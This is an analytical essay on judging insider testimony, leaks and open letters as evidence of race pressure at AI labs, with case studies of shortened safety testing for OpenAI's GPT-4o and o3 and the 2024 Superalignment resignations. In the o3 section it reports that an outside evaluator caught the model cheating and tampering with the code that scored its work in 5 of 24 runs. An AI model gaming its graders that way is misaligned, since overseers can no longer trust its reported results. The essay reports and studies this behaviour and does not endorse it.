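# Insider testimony and employee letters as evidence of race pressure inside AI labs

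## What insiders can and cannot know about a race

Since 2023, insiders at frontier AI labs have publicly claimed that the labs hurry because of their rivals. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. The insiders are current and former employees, contractors, board members and invited testers, all with access to facts that a lab does not publish. Some made their claims in resignation posts or open letters. Others spoke to reporters anonymously, leaked documents or testified under oath.

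Public arguments about whether AI labs are racing rely heavily on insider testimony, because outsiders have few other ways of finding out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information gap between the people who carry out a lab's safety rules and nearly everyone else. It lists release schedules among the commercially sensitive information that an outside reviewer might leak. A lab's reasons for choosing a release date are presumably at least as private, so the value of testimony about them depends greatly on what the speaker's role allowed them to see.

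### From training to release

A lab trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The lab saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Staff often use the model inside the company before customers get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different precautions at each stage. Before release, staff or outside specialists run safety evaluations, which test whether the model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. An evaluator might check whether the model can help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, or whether it can break into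 well-defended computer systems by itself.

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff evaluate models during development and again before deployment in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approving the release to doing more evaluation or strengthening protections. The group cannot delay a release on its own, because company leadership makes the decision, with oversight from a board committee.

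Testers learn most about a product from a nearly finished version, which exists only near the end of development. If training overruns and the release date doesn't move, they have less time to test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, notes that until recently outside evaluations often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. When time is short, testers are most likely to drop the slow work of trying different prompts and tools to draw out abilities that the model doesn't show at first. If they find no dangerous ability in two days, that is weak evidence that the model has none, although any they do find is a solid finding.

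Haste can also do damage earlier, during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a lab adopts such a rule, its staff can skimp on the documentation well before anyone outside has heard of the model.

A lab's safety framework can help outsiders check an insider's claim, such as that the lab skipped a required test, but vague wording often makes this difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether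 a company had kept a commitment. California can fine a lab up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Frameworks also change, so anyone checking a claim about a broken rule needs the version in force at the time. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document in May to line up its practices with Californian and European law, and by August the company was rewriting the main framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

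### Schedule pressure and race pressure

Schedule pressure is pressure to finish work in less time than the people doing it think they need. Race pressure is pressure on time, or on resources such as staff and computing power, that comes from fear that a rival will get ahead.

A launch date promised to a customer, a quarterly revenue target or a manager's optimism would hurry a team even at a company with no competitors. So would enthusiasm, because researchers who have just discovered that a method works want to see how far it goes, and some will work through the weekend without being asked. OpenAI gave a technical reason in its 2025 framework, attributing its faster pace of releases to advances in reasoning that improve a model with less training than before.

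To establish a claim of race pressure, one has to show that the lab cut time or resources, that a rival was the reason, and that safety work suffered.

Suppose a lab has set aside 21 days to evaluate a new model, but training finishes 11 days late. The lab keeps the launch date because a phone manufacturer has a contract to ship the model on its new handset that morning, so the evaluators get only ten days. One of them later resigns and writes that the company more than halved its testing to beat the competition. Anyone with the project calendar can confirm the cut, but the evaluator is wrong about the motive, because nobody who kept the date was thinking about a rival. It is still unclear whether safety work suffered. It may not have suffered much if the team worked late and finished every planned test, but it did suffer if the team dropped the long trials of whether the model can carry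 out a cyberattack in many steps.

In a second version of this case, there is no phone contract, and an executive holds the date because a rival has announced a launch for the following week. The evaluator has the same ten days, late nights and dropped trials. The two cases look identical to the evaluator, so even a careful, honest one could give the wrong reason for the deadline.

In practice, these motives mix. A revenue target may exist because investors compare the lab with its rivals, and the phone manufacturer may have threatened to take its business to one of them. It helps to ask whether the lab would have kept the same date if no rival had been close. Coinciding launches are weak evidence, since two companies may be aiming at the same conference. A message from the person who set the date, written at the time and giving the reason, is much stronger evidence.

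Looking only at schedules would miss part of the problem, because safety work also takes money and computing power. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a lab could cut back on an item of that size without changing any dates.

A shorter safety test can be as good as a longer one, so a cut in testing time doesn't necessarily mean that safety work has been harmed. OpenAI argued in its 2025 framework that more frequent releases call for evaluations that scale, with occasional deeper investigations to check that the quick tests still work. If an insider remembers six weeks of manual testing and now sees one week, the reason may be less rigour or better software. Readers need to know which tests disappeared to tell the difference.

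Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. A lab that relaxes a safeguard because a rival has already released a comparable model is responding to competition, but that is a different problem from race pressure unless the lab also cuts the time or resources for the work. Without such cuts, an insider's account of the decision is poor evidence of race pressure.

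### What each insider can see

An evaluator knows how many days the team had for testing, which tests it ran and which it dropped. Few evaluators attend the meeting where the company sets a launch date. A product or research manager is more likely to know why the company chose that date, but may have seen only a one-page summary of the test results. A junior researcher on another project may know neither the reason for the date nor the test results, but still have a strong sense of the mood at the company.

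Even senior insiders may not know whether a company is following its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues include senior management and the board, alongside employees with limited visibility, in their list of people who may be unable to tell. Directors rely on what executives report, so if nobody reports that tests were dropped, a director can truthfully say the board never heard of a problem.

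Only a few positions give a view of both the testing and the decision. SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI's job listing for a head of preparedness, who develops threat models, runs capability evaluations, sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions. This work feeds directly into release decisions, so someone in that position could plausibly speak to all parts of the test. Their direct knowledge ends when they leave the job.

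Invited testers are an unusual kind of insider because a contract sets out what they may see. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in staff from four outside organisations, under terms it published in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research agreed to place six people there for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the Apollo team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.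 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

The rule on conversations matters most for questions about motive. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which the team cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule should make the published findings more reliable by excluding office rumour. It also makes an invited tester unlikely to be a good source on why a launch date moved, since people mostly discuss such reasons in meetings and chat messages. thezvi also judges that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

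### Observation, hearsay and opinion

The resigning evaluator in the invented example could have made three kinds of claim. "We had ten days" is an observation. "My manager told me that the date was about a competitor" is hearsay. "The company cares more about winning than about safety" is an opinion. Resignation posts and interviews tend to mix these, often in a single paragraph, and the reader has to separate them.

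Hearsay is more useful here than its reputation in court suggests, because most people inside a large company learn the reasons for its decisions by being told them. Its value depends on how close the speaker was to the decision. The executive who set the date is a better source than a colleague who heard the reason at lunch. If twenty employees heard the same executive say at a staff meeting that a rival was about to launch, their accounts are good evidence that the executive said it, but they don't independently confirm that it was the real reason for the date. Corroboration has to come from a source that does not depend on the executive, such as a calendar, an email from before the dispute, or a second person who was in the room for the decision.

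Insiders' opinions are also useful on questions that no document can settle, such as whether ten days were enough to test a model properly. An evaluator who has tested several models is the right person to judge that, but has no special authority on the chief executive's motives.

### Six forms of evidence

Testimony about labs has reached the public in several forms, which differ in ways that matter for the test. The ratings below are rough, and an individual item may deserve a higher or lower rating than its category.

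| Form | Dated | Specific | Checkable | Costly to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation post | Yes, though after the events | Varies; confidentiality duties push it towards the general | The author's job, yes; the inside facts, seldom | Often, for the author's career and friendships |
| Open letter | Yes | Seldom, because many people must agree on the wording | The named signatures | Some cost to named serving staff, little to unnamed ones |
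| Anonymous remark to a reporter | The article is; the event may not be | Sometimes very | By the reporter, who may know the speaker's position; hardly by readers | Little, unless the name comes out |
| Leaked memo | Usually, and from the time itself | Usually | Yes, if the company or a recipient confirms it | To the leaker, yes; to the memo's author, not when writing it |
| Sworn testimony | Yes | Questioners can press for detail | Often, against documents and other witnesses | Yes; a deliberate lie risks prosecution |
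| Company admission | Yes | Often narrow, after lawyers have read it | Against the company's earlier statements | Yes, where it damages the company |

The cost column is the easiest to misread. Someone who gives up a job to speak probably means what they say, but sincerity doesn't let an evaluator see any more of the lab's decisions. An oath discourages lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes about motive. The anonymous remark is the least risky form for the speaker, and it is sometimes the only one open to a serving manager who knows exactly why a date moved.

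Leaked memos have the advantage that staff wrote them for colleagues, before any public argument began. But a manager who writes that a rival is months ahead may be trying to rouse a tired team, and a leaker chooses which memo to release. Internal records may also be less complete than outsiders imagine. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

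The same paper lists what a reviewer with full access could consult, including board minutes, approval emails, staff interviews, message threads and evaluation results. Roughly these records would settle whether a lab cut its testing and why. The public seldom sees any of them. It hears instead from insiders who chose to speak, who are not a random sample of the staff and sometimes have something to gain.

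A company's admission can stand in for some of those records when it goes against the company's own interest. A lab has little motive, for example, to invent the fact that it gave testers less time than planned. When a lab says it delayed a launch for safety, it may also be telling the truth, but the claim flatters the company, so readers should want to see the launch schedule.

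## Reports of shortened safety testing at OpenAI: GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech, images and text. In April 2025 it launched o3, a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before answering. Both times, insiders, most of them anonymous, told reporters that the company had left too little time for safety evaluations. OpenAI replied both times, and its replies settle some points that the accusations left open.

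### The week of tests on GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, then only a few months old. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date set by company leaders. The report relied on three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They said that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

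Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeated the story of the party a year later. The party proves little on its own, because companies book parties in advance and employees expected GPT-4o to pass. But it suggests that the leaders had settled on a launch date before they had any test results, and the company's own account supports this.

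That account came mainly from a representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously. He said he realised that testing time would be tight and raised it in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs and scheduled human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, to expect limited time for analysis. The representative said one week was enough for the tests, but he acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team did not want to repeat it.

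The fallback plan is a good answer to the charge that the tests were a formality, because a bad result would have changed what OpenAI released. But it only protected against problems the team could find within the week. If a dangerous ability had taken two weeks of varied prompting to draw out, nobody would have known to switch versions. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group shows that both reviewers and testers were short of time.

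OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and had committed to allocating more time in future. That commitment reads as an admission that the schedule had been too tight.

The three anonymous sources and the company's representative all describe a single week of hurried tests before a fixed date, even though the representative had good reason to play this down. They disagree mainly about whether the week was long enough. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February, and Jan Leike, who left days after the launch, complained more broadly that safety work was giving way to products. Nobody in the article attributes the date to pressure from a rival.

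### The Google conference

That claim appeared two months later in the Wall Street Journal. According to a summary by the technology site Beebom, the Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to release GPT-4o before Google's developer conference, I/O, to upstage the company. The Journal also reported that researchers had nine days for their evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check the results.

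Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a fuller account in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. Their sources said OpenAI knew that Google would use the conference, which opened on 14 May, to tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI scheduled its own event for 13 May to draw attention away from Google's model and prevent stories that Google was pulling ahead. One source said safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, despite objections from the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

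The exchange with Murati is the most useful part of this account because a member of a safety team could have witnessed it. It suggests that someone above her backed the date, or at least that she thought so. The article doesn't say whether the sources learned of the motive in the meeting that set the date or from office talk.

The number of separate witnesses is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues say that multiple sources independently confirmed aspects of the Journal's timeline, so the Journal is unlikely to have misreported what it heard. But the same few employees may have spoken to both publications, and perhaps to the Post as well, so the three articles can't be counted as three separate sets of witnesses. The discrepancy between one week and nine days is minor. Seven working days with a weekend in the middle span nine calendar days, and the Post may have counted only the tests while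 the others counted the whole period available for them.

OpenAI denied the story about Google and told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with what its preparedness representative had said in July. If the team agreed in April to launch an older version should the new one fail, then the event was going ahead whatever the tests found, and something other than the tests determined its date.

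Google is the best available explanation, though not the only possible one. The dates coincide, several people who say they know the reason cite Google, and OpenAI's denial fits poorly with its earlier account. If those people are right, the two companies were competing for publicity. OpenAI would have lost some headlines by waiting another week, but the delay would hardly have changed which company had the better model.

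### A later finding on persuasion

Kahn and colleagues also report that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing by launch day. The safety team had preliminarily judged GPT-4o safe to release. Afterwards, according to one source, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated this risk as medium, but the researcher told colleagues that it might be high. The company had said it would not release a model rated high on any of its safety measures.

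OpenAI acknowledged that tests after the launch had produced higher ratings, but attributed them to a flaw in the tests' methodology and stood by the medium rating. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely.

This could well be true, since persuasion is difficult to measure and a careless experiment can easily inflate the score. Even so, two sets of tests gave conflicting results about whether the model was fit to release, and OpenAI discovered this only after releasing it. With another week or two, the team might have found the discrepancy and traced it to the flaw before launch. The argument that the model has been used safely is weaker, because people who have been talked into a false belief don't usually report it as a fault in the product.

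Outside evaluators didn't publish results on GPT-4o in time to make up for OpenAI's reportedly shortened testing. METR is a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Its *Evaluation reports* page lists a GPT-4o report dated 7 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch, and a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's next major model, dated 12 September, the day OpenAI unveiled it. This is only a hint that outside testing was better coordinated the second time, because a publication date doesn't show when the testing took place.

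Inside the company, though, o1 seems to have caused similar arguments. One source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed to release it almost as soon as training ended, largely to show prospective investors that OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. Many of Murati's teams thought it wasn't ready, and the team that refines a trained model's answers was still working on it weeks after the release. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release had shown rigorous evaluation. The evidence is weaker for o1 than for GPT-4o because only one source described the motive. If that account is accurate, OpenAI was hurrying to raise money, and rivals mattered because investors were comparing the company with them.

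### Eight testers and the o3 model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to the Investing.com summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNet article, describes them as staff or third-party testers. They said they had "just days" for evaluations that once would have taken several months. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Some had less than a week for o3, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

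Eight such people are a strong source on how much time testers had, but a much weaker one on why OpenAI shortened it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap models had recently drawn a lot of attention.

In the longest quotation about o3, which Windows Central takes from the report, a person involved in testing the model gave a different reason for the shortened testing: "there is more demand for it". The person said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and called the new approach reckless. A company facing heavy demand also worries that customers will go elsewhere, so the remark doesn't rule out race pressure, but the person didn't say that a rival set the date.

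The testers also made two specific complaints. The first was about fine-tuning, which here means training a copy of a model further on specialised data, such as biology, to see how dangerous it could become if someone were determined to misuse it. OpenAI had committed to such tests. According to The Decoder's summary, it had run them only on older, less capable models, and its safety report on the smaller o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The second came from a former technical employee, who called it bad practice to test checkpoints (versions saved during development) when the company would keep developing the model before release.

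OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

A few days later, OpenAI published the system card, or safety report, for o3. The card describes four sets of biological tests, including 350 virology questions that the model could not have seen in training and a set of laboratory problems that OpenAI also gave to 19 scientists with doctorates for comparison. The claim by researchers in City AM's article that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons therefore looks overstated. OpenAI ran many of the tests on "helpful-only" versions, which it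 had trained not to refuse dangerous requests, so refusals could not hide what the model knew. But removing refusals is different from teaching the model more biology, so the complaint about fine-tuning largely stands.

According to the card, testing of o3 and the smaller o4-mini by METR, an outside group, "spanned 15 days", all of it on earlier checkpoints. The Decoder later called it a three-week evaluation, which fits if METR was counting working days. Either way, METR had more time than the testers in the newspaper's report who had less than a week.

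METR still said publicly that it had carried out the evaluation "in a relatively short time", as reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. It had used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected that more effort would have drawn out higher performance. This is the best corroboration of the newspaper's report, because a named organisation is admitting to limits in its own work. However, METR may have been among the newspaper's eight sources, in which case its statement adds a name and detail but not another source.

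### Is six months against a few days a fair comparison?

The contrast with GPT-4 made the story striking, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the model finished training in August 2022 and OpenAI had since been evaluating it, attacking it with hostile prompts and improving it. The months before release therefore included a good deal of work on improving the model as well as testing it.

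OpenAI's outside testers did not work on GPT-4 full time. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them, including academics, lawyers and security researchers. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months. A specialist who tested o3 full time for five days could have spent as many hours on it as any of these testers spent on GPT-4.

Spreading testing hours over a longer period has advantages, though. A tester whose attack fails can think about why and come back weeks later with a better one. OpenAI also used the GPT-4 team's findings to retrain the model before launch, which takes time however hard the testers work. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with GPT-4's testing said some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months in. If that is right, testers with only a few days would have missed them unless better tools had sped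 up the search.

Better tools are a large part of OpenAI's defence. Its o3 system card says that staff ran evaluations throughout training, then a final automated set on the launch candidates. Much of the testing had therefore happened before the last few days, and an outside tester wouldn't necessarily have seen it. The complaint that tests were too short is also in tension with the complaint that they were run on early checkpoints, because a lab that wants longer tests without delaying its launch has to start on an unfinished model. Repeating the quick tests on the final version is a reasonable compromise, provided the model doesn't change much in between. OpenAI says it doesn't, but nobody can easily repeat the slower tests that outsiders run.

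The results only partly support a further defence, that testers already knew roughly what to expect because o3 was one step in a series. o3 refused harmful requests about as well as its predecessor o1, but METR found that it surpassed projections from earlier trends on autonomous tasks. METR also caught it cheating in about 1% of all attempts. In one experiment, it successfully tampered with the code that scored its work in 5 of 24 runs. OpenAI itself wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and even a modest improvement deserves careful testing when a model is that close to a danger threshold.

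*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles documented testing windows and the standards that apply to them. One of these standards, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a more useful benchmark than GPT-4. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR's 15 days on o3 fall somewhat short of that, and the nine days for GPT-4o are less than half. The code did not yet exist when either model launched, but the comparison suggests that the people complaining were not asking for too much.

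### How far each case meets the three-part test

| | GPT-4o, May 2024 | o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Was time or resource cut? | Yes. OpenAI conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and promised more time in future. | Yes, for at least some testers. OpenAI defended faster testing as more efficient. |
| Was a rival the reason? | Probably, at least in part. Several anonymous sources point to Google's conference. OpenAI denied it. | Possibly. Sources mention rivals, but the tester quoted on o3 blamed demand. OpenAI's reported replies concern its methods. |
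| Did safety work suffer? | Probably. OpenAI conceded that later tests gave a higher risk rating, but blamed those tests. | Probably, to an unknown degree. METR reported limited effort, and fine-tuned tests lagged behind the models. OpenAI said its testing was adequate. |

OpenAI conceded the most about its testing schedule, where a denial would have been easiest to expose. Dozens of people knew how many days they had spent on GPT-4o, but perhaps only a handful knew why the launch date was 13 May. This pattern doesn't show that the company was hiding a motive, since a company with nothing to hide would also find it easier to confirm a schedule than to prove a reason. OpenAI's admissions can therefore be enough for the first part of the test, which concerns the schedule, but they help little with the second, which concerns the reason for it.

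The o3 report has more sources than the Post's report on GPT-4o, but it is weaker evidence of race pressure. The GPT-4o case includes a particular rival, a particular event and a refusal to move the date, all of which an internal email or a named witness could confirm or refute. Competition is a plausible background factor for o3, but none of the published details connects it to a decision about how long testers would have.

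### Testing time for the 2026 models

According to miclchen, GPT-5 (August 2025) apparently had the longest documented period of outside access among recent models, so testing windows did not keep shrinking steadily after o3.

By July 2026, however, some outside testers were again describing cuts. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, which further reduced the testing they could do. The article is about frontier labs in general, so it doesn't show that OpenAI made these cuts. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the problems to labs giving access voluntarily. He said testers have to stay on good terms with the labs, which presumably also makes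 testers more reluctant to complain by name.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, outside testers had more kinds of access than METR described for o3. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so it is less independent than METR's name might suggest. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of the railfree version and of a version representative of the launch candidate.

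OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. It reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours, a measure of computing time on specialised chips, on an automated search for prompts that would reliably defeat the safeguards. That is a large effort, and it somewhat supports the company's argument about automation. The figure can't be compared with the six months of testing for GPT-4 or the days for o3, because thousands of chips can get through 700,000 hours in a few weeks.

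Some evaluators now think the debate over testing time should not focus on the period just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. In the summer of 2026, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training to strengthen its safeguards, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a new alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. If labs do more of their testing earlier, outsiders will be able to infer less about how thoroughly a model was tested from the number of days between its completion and launch.

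## The 2024 resignations from OpenAI and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, both leaders of its best-known safety team resigned, and one publicly criticised the company. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about the risks of AI. Some newspapers presented the letter as a warning about a reckless race. Most of these people gave their names, unlike the sources on GPT-4o's testing, but they said much less than those sources about deadlines.

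### What Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo said

The safety team, Superalignment, had existed for less than a year. OpenAI created it in July 2023 to find ways to control future AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

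Leike first announced his departure with the words "I resigned." On 17 May he explained why in a series of posts, which thezvi's *OpenAI: Exodus* reproduces in full. Some of what he wrote came from his direct experience as the team's leader and an executive. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and in recent months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power), which made its research harder and harder to do.

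The rest of what Leike wrote is judgement. He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. In his best-known line, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was writing about "the past years" and didn't mention GPT-4o, a launch date or a rival. thezvi presumed that GPT-4o, launched four days earlier, was one of these products, which is a natural reading.

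William Saunders, another member of the team, had resigned on 15 February. He posted a note on LessWrong, an online forum, about some of his work, and when someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". By July he was making much the same complaint as Leike, and he later testified before the Senate. A contract that forbade him to criticise the company could explain his early silence, but many people leave a job without saying why.

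Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April after about two years. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system as smart as any person. This was a prediction about a situation that had not yet arisen, so it can't be checked against records from 2024. His position also gave him no obvious view of how executives set launch dates.

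Kokotajlo made a claim that was easier to check in August, when he told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He had left before many of them, so he must have learned part of this from others. But the article names several people who had gone, including another co-founder, John Schulman, and anyone could check those departures. The fall is evidence that OpenAI had fewer safety researchers, but weaker evidence that the company had cut safety staff, because Kokotajlo described people leaving individually, not being laid off.

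### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest of these claims to check, because OpenAI publicly pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" when it announced the Superalignment team.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter and gave the team a much smaller share. Researchers could also request "flex" compute for new projects between reviews, but management routinely turned the team down. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI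 did not respond to Kahn.

This is strong testimony about resources. People on a research team know when they ask for chips and don't get them, and Leike said much the same under his own name. A team member also told TechCrunch, in a passage thezvi quotes, that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised share. That person may have been one of Kahn's six sources.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One source told Kahn that the company never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for the first three years and the rest in the fourth.

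The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 might be quite little by 2027, since computing use was growing exponentially. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and doubled its total every year, it would have 1,600 by July 2027, and the promised 20 would be 1.25% of them.

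According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. If OpenAI had always meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, this would have been enough to keep the promise up to May 2024. But OpenAI disbanded the team that month, before the large final instalment was due, and didn't offer this defence when Kahn asked for comment. If the promise meant 5% a year, the team probably received too little, though the size of the shortfall depends on whether the New Yorker's figure is a share of the July 2023 total or of a later, larger one.

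Nobody Kahn quotes blamed a rival for the shortage of computing power. Five sources said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then rehired him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work. The sources said his absence left the team without the only member who had enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of computing power from the start. thezvi also favoured an internal explanation, arguing that a company so good at raising money was more likely to be having a culture clash or a political fight than to lack resources.

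Competition could still have been a factor. A chip running a safety experiment can't also train the next model or serve a customer, and that tradeoff matters more to a company worried about its rivals. But any outsider could infer this. None of the insiders said that management had refused the team's requests in order to keep up with Google or anyone else.

The shortage of computing power seems to have harmed safety research. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team was researching future systems, however, so this is weak evidence of how well OpenAI tested the models it was about to release.

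### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman first replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On 18 May, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a longer statement citing OpenAI's calls for international governance of AGI, its work to release GPT-4 safely and its Preparedness Framework. They said that future systems would require an enormous amount of groundwork, that they didn't yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

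Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treated the remark about timelines as an answer to the charge that OpenAI was rushing products to market, but the remark concerned only the future. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o five days earlier, and according to a source cited by Fortune, Murati had told safety teams she couldn't change the launch date.

Altman and Brockman didn't mention the promised 20% or dispute that the team had been short of computing power. Their silence is weak evidence, since people choose what to answer. But the promise was public and Leike had just complained of a shortage, so if he was wrong, his complaint was an obvious thing to correct. Altman's "he's right" is too broad to confirm any particular fact.

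The statement does suggest a possible reason for the shortage other than haste. Kahn noted that Altman and Brockman put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. If they believed this was the better way to make AI safe, they could have given Superalignment too few chips without being in a hurry. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered a similar defence of OpenAI's decision to move the team's researchers into its main research arm, where they would no longer be isolated. He granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The defence would also be more convincing if OpenAI had announced that it had changed its mind about the 20% before the team's leaders resigned.

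### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their OpenAI shares or both. The fear about shares came from the company's non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise OpenAI.

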